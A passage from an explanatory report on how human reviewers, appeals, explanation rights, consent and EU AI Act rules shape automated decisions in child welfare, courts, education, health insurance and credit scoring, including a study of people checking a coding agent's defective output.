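Much of the encouraging evidence comes from child welfare. De-Arteaga and co-authors found that hotline workers deciding which reports to investigate were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and one by Cheng and co-authors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In the Allegheny study, workers' judgement narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

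Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, linked child protection decisions to hospital records to examine whether the right children received help, which a narrower gap doesn't show. Their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, took place in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports.

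For randomly chosen families, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. An algorithm calculated the score from past child welfare records, which the teams could already read. Consulting the score was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

Children for whom the teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall. They investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. Racial and other disparities in harm fell by about half, but these estimates weren't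 statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 4% of the sample was Black.

The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that it made a family's history easier to piece together, so they could focus more on the current allegation and on changes in the home. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had recorded uncertainty.

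This trial compared teams' decisions with and without the algorithm's score. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone would have on both efficiency and equity. That estimate depends on modelling, whereas the fall in injuries comes directly from the randomised comparison. Fitzpatrick and co-authors evaluated a similar tool at another agency, but after COVID disrupted their study, it could not detect effects on children, so it is not evidence for or against the hospital result.

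*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of what people add. It examined records from a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 students to specially trained advisors and 517 to standard advising. The specially trained advisors had an algorithm that flagged students at academic risk. They also reviewed degree plans regularly and met students to offer help. After four years, their students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher than those of students in standard advising, and after six years more of their students had graduated.

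Five advisors held 5,269 meetings over the first four years and recorded what they did in each. Schechtman and colleagues looked for evidence that advisors had responded to information the algorithm did not have. For example, an advisor might send only one of two students with the same school grades, test scores and family finances to career counselling. If students who receive that advice later do consistently better or worse than others with the same data, the advisor may have noticed something in the meeting. By this test, advisors plausibly used outside information to target about two in three interventions. Their notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

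The test can rule out expertise but can't prove it, because the advice itself may have changed the students' grades. The original trial tested the whole programme, so it can't separate the effect of the advisors' judgement from that of the alerts or the extra attention. Of the eleven institutions that ran the trial, only Georgia State found significant benefits, so buying the same software evidently did not guarantee the same advising.

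### When the score hardly matters

Other field studies found that reviewers' decisions changed little in response to the system. Stevenson and Doleac studied the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges at first responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the tool's designers expected did not appear.

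Imai and co-authors made a cleaner comparison in a later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial score built from nine factors, in some cases and withheld it in others. Showing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

That result may partly reflect the trial's design. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part, and that the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing from half the files but rely more on one supplied in every case. Raji and Liu's simulations, which use the trial's data, show that such effects could distort the result, but not how much they did in Dane County.

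Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models with similar accuracy from slightly different historical data. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score an officer saw.

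An applicant who happened to receive the more favourable score was not meaningfully more likely to get in. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a chance difference in modelling could decide a student's future. But the finding doesn't show that officers chose well, since there is no agreed standard for a correct admissions decision. It also doesn't show whether seeing a score affected their decisions, because every application had one.

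Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on courts in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also report that six pretrial tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A well-informed judge therefore has plenty of room to improve on the recommendation, even if most judges in the bail study did not.

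### Checking a coding agent's work

When an AI agent does a whole piece of work, the reviewer has to judge something they did not write and may not have watched being made. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised an agent writing short computer programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

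Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had looked at the code before accepting it, as the following figures show.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
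| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. The largest drop-off was between doing any check and doing one that could reveal the defect. For example, one program was supposed to keep a running total of charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but still did not realise what it meant.

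Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. They chose better checks and understood the results better, but did not check more often. Practice alone may explain some of this improvement, since every participant received feedback.

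A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to undo that. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the automatic check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### Why the results differ

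How much reviewers can improve decisions depends largely on whether they know anything the system doesn't. Child protection teams had the new allegation, while the algorithm had only the family's history. College advisors could talk to the student. But in the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals only the information they had put into the models. The professionals could apply their own values, but they had no extra facts to help them correct a bad prediction. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people resist discriminatory advice, but a poor test of whether a caseworker who can gather more information can improve on a score.

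Grimon and Mills consider the results of their child protection trial consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations by Vaccaro and co-authors, because the social workers had a built-in advantage over the algorithm and understood what went into its score. Older research had left open whether people improve on algorithms in general. After these two studies, it makes more sense to ask what a particular group of people can contribute.

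Extra information can also make reviewers' decisions worse. The less skilled bail judges had access to the same kinds of facts as the skilled ones, but relied on uninformative facts such as an out-of-state address. Giving reviewers more information will therefore help some of them but give others more uninformative facts to rely on.

Incentives can change decisions even when the information stays the same. Judges in Kentucky already had risk predictions when the state added bail recommendations based on them. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions although the predictions had not changed. Albright, the economist who studied this, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant reoffends, because part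 of the blame falls on the recommendation.

Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Human discretion therefore increased a racial disparity in Kentucky, though it reduced one in Allegheny County, so a law that merely preserves discretion could have either effect.

Public pressure doesn't reliably make reviewers more careful either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges were apparently protecting themselves, since misconduct rates hardly changed.

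The effect of workload is harder to isolate. Raji and Liu suggest that reviewers who see too many high-risk flags may stop responding because they can't act on them all, and that frequent false alarms may have the same effect by destroying trust. They cite research on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which even a few bad predictions could make clinicians stop paying attention. In the child protection trial, the score seems to have reduced the work for staff, who had only minutes for each family, but it could add to their work if every high score required a written response.

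Time spent on a case is not a reliable measure of care. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find the defect, but repairing it also took time. A manager who judged care by typing would also have been misled, because successful reviewers spent a larger share of the task not typing.

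The studies also measure different things, which explains some of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of success or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Professionals alone, with a fair system and with a discriminatory one | Bias in choices, and earnings |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges against the algorithm at the same release rate | Missed court dates and new arrests |
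| Grimon and Mills | Teams with and without access to a score | Children's hospital admissions |
| Schechtman and colleagues | Advisors' interventions for students who look alike in the data | Later grades and continued enrolment |
| Lee and colleagues | A higher or lower score for similar applicants | Whether the applicant got in |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Correct, secretly defective and visibly failing code | Whether the participant fixed the defect |

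Of these, the bail study comes closest to measuring what an office would lose by removing its reviewers. The child protection trial measures what an office would gain by giving its staff a score. An office could see both effects, either one or neither. For example, teams working alone might overlook 100 endangered children a year, and teams with a score might overlook 80. Relying on the score alone might then mean overlooking 70 or 90, and the first two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

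Fairness and accuracy can also conflict. Reviewers might narrow a racial gap by correcting unfair scores or by ignoring accurate ones. Changing decisions also does not necessarily improve people's lives. In Virginia, judges altered sentences without making the public safer. Hospital admissions are unusually good evidence because they record what happened to the child, independently of the office's assessment of its own decision.

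### What laboratory tasks leave out

A major advantage of laboratory experiments is that researchers know which outputs are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues could count every defect that reviewers missed because they had planted the defects themselves, whereas Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Planting defects also makes them far more common than usual. Four of the six coding tasks contained one, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and they knew this after the first round. A caseworker who sees one wrong decision among ten or a hundred right ones may do worse. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked serious work more. The 39% success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in an office. It also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of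 defects would have produced a different figure.

A single laboratory session cannot show how reviewers' behavior changes over months. Virginia's judges gradually relied less on the scores they were given, and reviewers elsewhere may come to trust a system too much or lose the skill to question it.

Laboratory experiments also don't reproduce the organisation around a reviewer. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals earned an average of about €4 to €6 from their choices and had no manager to please, yet in interviews they said that at work the company's interests came first. They based their choices on a short list of each applicant's characteristics and could not ask the applicants anything. Child protection workers had colleagues who could challenge them, and Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity in bigger teams, a difference that an experiment on people working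 alone would miss.

Field trials can include these conditions only if they treat the reviewer as part of what they are testing. Raji and Liu point to a design from labour economics that has rarely been used in this field. Researchers would randomly vary the share of cases in which each reviewer sees a score, and also randomly choose those cases. With enough reviewers, such a trial could show whether people who see a score every day behave differently from people who see one occasionally. The Dane County trial could not show this because it had only one judge.

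## Appeals, explanations and consent for the people affected

When a wrong decision gets past the reviewer, or nobody reviewed it, the affected person may be the only one with a reason to reopen the case. To succeed, they must learn that an automated system played a part, find out why it counted against them, and object to somebody with the power to act, who must examine the case afresh. The organisation must then provide whatever it wrongly refused. Someone must also trace the mistake to its cause and correct the system, because the same fault may have hurt people who never complained.

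### How the chain breaks

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked public records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that the court observed that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion into their private lives nor guard against it. A rejected jobseeker is in much the same position if the employer doesn't tell her that software ranked her below the cut-off.

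Notice without an explanation gives people little to argue with. Someone who knows only that her claim scored too low can say the result is unfair, but she can't point out that the office has the wrong income on file. Even with a good explanation, she may not challenge the decision. An appeal takes time, documents and some confidence in dealing with officials, and people who have just lost their income may be short of all three.

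The fresh review is often less independent than its name suggests. If the second official sees the same score and the same incomplete file, anchoring can lead them to the same answer, and the appeal becomes another round of rubber-stamping. Unlike routine review, an appeal lets the person supply evidence the system never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, but this helps only if the official is willing to read it.

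A remedy can arrive too late to help much, since back payment of a benefit doesn't recover a flat that the claimant lost while waiting. Failure to correct the system after a successful appeal is the hardest problem to notice. An appeals unit can pay the claimant and close the file without telling the team that runs the system, and next month's applicants then get the same wrongful refusal.

### A right to an explanation

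The leading European case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes what happened when she asked for the reason.

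Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it didn't have to say more because of a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which wasn't enough for her to understand her score.

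That decision was final, but CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further. CK sued again. By then there were clear signs that the agency had given her untrue information, because it showed very good credit standing while her actual profile rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

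In February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the system is complex. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed account of every step does not count as an explanation, because most people could not follow either. The Court recognised this right because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

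The Court also ruled that an organisation claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because the rule generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

CK may still find it hard to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With those she could have tested the agency's account. The Court instead emphasized an account she could understand, which is easier to use but harder to verify. If the agency claims secrecy, she depends on a regulator or judge to examine what it withholds.

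The GDPR right described in the ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may argue that it does not apply once an employee takes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, can apply even when a person makes the decision. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using a system, takes on the basis of the system's output. The system must belong to one of the Act's listed "high-risk" categories, which include employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

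Someone who meets these conditions can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides this right, so in CK's case the GDPR would apply instead.

It is unclear how useful Article 86 is yet. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it seems to apply already, even though the rules for classifying the systems it covers do not.

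BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, warns that the right could become purely formal. BEUC wants explanations good enough for people to spot a possible breach, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and report it to the authority that enforces the Act. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. The article itself guarantees neither, and BEUC, as a consumer lobby, has reason to read it generously. FPF found that several EU countries had still not appointed the necessary authorities, so some people might have nowhere to complain.

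### What the applicant could change

The Court of Justice suggested that an explanation like CK's could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This helps only if the person can change the data. An applicant who is told that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger may have an accurate explanation, but she can't act on it.

Computer scientists use the term recourse for a change within the affected person's power that would turn a refusal into an approval. Ustun and co-authors (2019) gave it a formal definition in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Let x be the person's data, f the system's decision rule, a a change to the data, and A(x) the set of changes open to that person. The best recourse is the change that solves this problem:

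minimise cost(a), subject to a being in A(x) and f(x + a) = approval

A person's recourse is the least demanding feasible change that would turn a rejection into an approval. The change might demand money, time or effort, and somebody has to choose how to measure that. If no feasible change leads to approval, the person has no recourse.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 10 on this formula:

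score = 4 × income in tens of thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 12 − 5 = 7, which is 3 points short. Each extra €10,000 of income adds 4 points, so she needs to earn another €7,500 a year.

| Change to the applicant's data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by €5,000 | 9 | Refusal |
| Income rises by €7,500 | 10 | Approval |
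| Lender deletes a missed payment recorded by mistake | 12 | Approval |

If the applicant really missed the payment, she can't undo it, and under this formula she can only get approved by earning more. But if the lender recorded it by mistake, correcting the file would get her approved at once. Telling her to earn €7,500 more would then be asking her to work overtime to make up for the lender's error. She needs to see both the data the lender used and the easiest change that would get her approved.

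Recourse also depends on her circumstances. If she could raise her income by at most €5,000, she would have no recourse, while someone with the same score who was about to be promoted might have plenty. A lender or regulator can repeat the calculation for every refused applicant to count how many the model leaves with no way to qualify, which accuracy figures don't show.

The definition takes the lender's model as given, which limits how much it can help the applicant. In this formula, one missed payment counts as much as €12,500 of annual income. She might reasonably object to that weighting, but she can't learn about it from the advice to "earn €7,500 more". The lender can also change the rules while she is following the advice. If it has raised the threshold to 11 by the time her income reaches €37,500, she will need another €2,500.

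Recourse makes most sense when the refusal was correct under the lender's own rules and the person wants to qualify next time. Someone who was refused a benefit she was eligible for needs an appeal instead, because she shouldn't have to change anything about her life to get it.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and often require the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded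 at least in part.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals reversed only about 9% of refusals. An appeal system corrects little when most people never use it. The figures include refusals by people as well as by software, so they don't measure the accuracy of automated decisions.

The share of refusals that were mistakes may be lower than the four in five reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the right documents. Nobody examined the roughly 3.6 million refusals that went unchallenged. If only a fifth of them were wrong, more than 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly twice the number of refusals reversed on appeal.

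Appeal rates also varied between insurers, from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. A low rate could mean that an insurer explains its refusals well or that it makes appealing difficult. Kaiser's appeals succeeded least often, which fits the first explanation better, but 51% still succeeded.

More recent figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected data for 2025 from the largest insurers in three markets. Appeals against refusals of non-urgent requests succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The new data cover fewer insurers and exclude urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage isn't evidence of a decline. Insurers don't have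 to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of refusals they reversed.

Automatic outside review may partly explain the difference between the three markets. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of this review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. This is plausible, although the markets differ in many other ways.

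Winning an appeal doesn't undo the delay, which matters especially to someone who has just left hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that federal inspectors found refusal rates for some kinds of care needed at that stage were high, and well above the rate for requests in general.

The benefits office from the earlier example would have similar trouble. Suppose that of the 600 people it wrongly refused, 60 appeal and 48 win. Appeals then correct 8% of wrongful refusals, leaving 552 eligible people without benefits. The office's total errors fall only from 1,000 to 952.

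An appeals panel that decided every case correctly would help 60 people instead of 48, while doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would help 96. The office would therefore do better to spend money on clearer letters, longer deadlines and help with the forms. It could also review refusals without waiting for complaints. Even the weaker reviewer described earlier, checking only refusals, would help 240 people, five times as many as the appeals do, but would also reverse 120 correct refusals.

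The 48 successful appeals can do more good as evidence of what causes wrongful refusals. Suppose the office studies them and finds that the same missing database field caused half of the refusals that were overturned. If that is also true of the other wrongful refusals, repairing the field would prevent about 300 a year. The estimate is rough because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those wrongly refused, but the office would learn where to look for faults.

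### Consent before the decision

Consent is supposed to give people a say before anything happens to them. Singh (2022) argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that consent can make an action legitimate when it would otherwise infringe someone's autonomy, as when it makes taking someone's property borrowing rather than stealing. The paper doesn't test how consent works in practice, but its criteria for valid consent are useful for judging a consent form. The person must communicate agreement freely, be mentally fit and paying attention, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. The party asking must not mislead them or hold them in its power.

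If the benefits office adds a box to its form that reads "I agree to automated processing of my claim", a tick communicates agreement but meets few of the other conditions on the list. Few applicants will know how the system uses their records, many will tick without reading, and someone who needs the money for rent can't sensibly refuse. Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from a desperate person, and many benefit claimants are in that position.

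Online services often rely on a similar approach called "notice and choice", which goes back to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. The organisation tells people how it will use their data and asks them to agree. Singh cites research showing that people accept whatever terms they are offered, because the terms are complicated and cannot be negotiated.

The EU's GDPR generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. One exception is when a person explicitly consents, but that person keeps the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, so an organisation can't use consent to avoid appeals.

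John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by living there. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent meaningless, since people who don't consent are governed the same way as people who do. Whether consent is real at the benefits office likewise depends on what happens to an applicant who leaves the box blank. She has a real choice if a caseworker then decides her claim just as quickly and carefully. But if she would wait six months or get nothing, ticking the box shows only that she needed the money. Decentralised identity, which lets people hold their own credentials and choose which to disclose, could give her more control over her data, but it wouldn't change the office's terms.

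Consent has other limits even when the choice is free. A household's claim may include data about a partner who never signed the form. An office cannot make fraud checks depend on consent, because the people committing fraud would refuse. Consent also does not make the system more accurate. If all 10,000 applicants gave valid consent, the system would still wrongly refuse 600 of them.

### Acting together

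People who act alone have nobody to compare themselves with. If three applicants to the lender in the earlier example obtained their data and scores and shared them, they could compare how the lender treated each of them.

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €30,000 | 1 | 7 |
| B | €40,000 | 1 | 11 |
| C | €30,000 | 0 | 12 |

A and B differ only in income, so €10,000 must be worth 4 points. A and C differ only in the missed payment, so that must take off 5 points. None of them could have worked this out alone. A real model may have dozens of inputs and combine them in complicated ways, so a group would need far more members and probably a statistician. But the group could also find patterns that no individual explanation would reveal, such as lower scores across a whole district. The Vienna court's expert similarly asked for other people's scores, but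 that raised questions about their privacy. Volunteers who pool their own data largely avoid this problem.

Unions and campaign groups can also pay for cases that no individual could afford. Drivers with union support took Uber and Ola to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Biber notes that the court found in 2023 that several of the platforms' processes were automated decisions. Civil rights groups and the Dutch trade union federation FNV brought the SyRI case, in which the court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The ruling helped people who could not have appealed individually because they had no idea that the government might have scored them.

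One person's legal challenge can sometimes make an automated system's code public for a whole town. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg automated various welfare decisions, but neither officials nor the developer gave satisfactory answers about how the system worked. A journalist, Freddi Ramel, went to court to see the code. Trelleborg argued it was a trade secret, but the court decided it was a public document. Ramel relied on Sweden's freedom of information law, which wouldn't have given him access to a private bank's credit model.

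These victories are a poor guide to how often collective action works, since failed attempts attract less attention. Collective action is also easier for some people than others. Drivers for the same platform can find each other and join a union, but people rejected by the same hiring tool have probably never met.

Another approach is to involve affected people while the system is still being designed. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council on Smart Check, but carried on with it for 20 months after the council asked it to stop.

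Critics call this sort of participation token. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens had. She used "placation" for arrangements in which people may advise but officials keep the right to decide, and classed it as tokenism, along with informing and consulting people. In her ranking, citizens had real power only at the higher levels, starting with partnership.

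By that standard, Amsterdam's council was token. That verdict is a little harsh, because the council did change the model, and an elected city government has good reasons not to give an advisory committee a veto. The council also objected to the whole scheme, which an appellant can't do because an appeal covers only the result in her own case.

A city that wanted to respond to this criticism could let participants decide something specific, such as the cut-off for an investigation, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected their advice. It would also have to consult them before it had spent most of the budget. We can't tell from Amsterdam's experience whether a council with more power would have made better decisions, but such a council might have prevented the city from running a pilot.

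## How regulation constrains a decision system

Regulation gives an organisation duties even if nobody complains, whereas an appeal begins only when somebody does. Some of these duties apply before the system makes its first decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains most of the instruments lawmakers use, and an imaginary credit-scoring product shows how they fit together.

Suppose a software company trains a model to score loan applicants, and a bank uses the scores to decide who gets credit. The EU AI Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer, and gives each its own duties. How strict these duties are depends on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses outright and allows "high-risk" uses on strict conditions. Companies that provide or deploy chatbots and programs that generate images or text mainly have to make clear that AI is involved. For most other systems,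 the Act imposes almost no duties.

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it also classifies AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices as high-risk. The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. A credit scorecard whose weights an employee chose by hand may therefore fall outside it, even if the scorecard would refuse the same people as a system the Act covers.

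### Bans and start dates

A ban is the simplest way to regulate a decision system, because authorities usually don't have to weigh test results. The AI Act prohibits social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A credit score based on income and past debts is not social scoring, but one that penalised applicants for their political posts might be.

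Some bans are harder to define. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. General image generators can also produce such pictures, so lawmakers had to add conditions. Selling a generator is illegal if such pictures are its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Authorities applying the ban will have to make a technical judgment about whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

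The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Guides that still give August 2026 as the start date for these duties are out of date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the postponed rules |
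| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A high-risk system that is already on the market when its duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the model rather than the individual copy, so if the software company sells its credit model to one bank in November 2027, it can go on selling the unchanged model to other banks. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning the product, even when a redesign would improve it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

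The GDPR and discrimination law already protect borrowers when lenders score their credit. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the start date for new EU rules on consumer lending, which cover the data lenders use.

### From legal duty to test evidence

Suppose the company instead launches its credit model in January 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. The company must first assess and reduce the risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give the bank instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

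One of these duties is to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify how much bias is too much. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that turn such duties into procedures. Following them is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard has met the duties it covers. A standard on bias might require the company to choose a measure of fairness, justify the choice, test the system on enough people from each group, and set a limit on the gap between groups before seeing the results.

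The company then produces the evidence, for example by testing the model on 18,000 people who repaid earlier loans to see how many it would have refused.

| Group (illustrative) | People who repaid | Model would have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 15,000 | 1,350 | 9% |
| Ethnic minority | 3,000 | 450 | 15% |

The model fails and needs more work if the company set its limit at three percentage points, but passes if the limit is ten. The result therefore depends on a number the company may have chosen itself. The test also leaves out everyone lenders refused in the past, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

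The company needs to know people's ethnicity to make this table, and data protection law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive. The European Union lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the bank could run its own check, but the Omnibus did not require it to.

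For most listed uses, including credit scoring, no outside body has to approve the evidence before launch. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", and *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration that the system complies. The declaration makes the provider legally answerable for its claims, but a mistake that its own staff overlooked can easily go undetected.

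### Impact assessments and public registers

The provider can't know how every bank will use its model. A bank might offer small overdrafts or mortgages, and might refuse people automatically or send them to an employee. The bank must therefore carry out an impact assessment before using a credit-scoring system. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect and what harm it could do them. The bank must also plan for human oversight and for what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Public bodies have the same duty for most high-risk systems.

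The bank sends the results to the authority that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to publish them. The Omnibus lets the bank reuse relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires. It also requires the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, to supply a questionnaire. This avoids writing the same thing twice, but it could also make it easier to finish the form without thinking about the people at this particular bank.

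A public register gives outsiders some information. Providers must enter most high-risk systems for the listed uses in an EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private banks don't have to. A journalist could therefore find out that the credit model exists and what it is for, but not necessarily which banks use it. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch register was more useful because it described how one office used the system.

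Some providers can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that their system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still document their reasons and register the system, though the Omnibus reduced the information they have to enter. The exception doesn't cover a credit model that profiles individuals.

### Audits, monitoring and inspection

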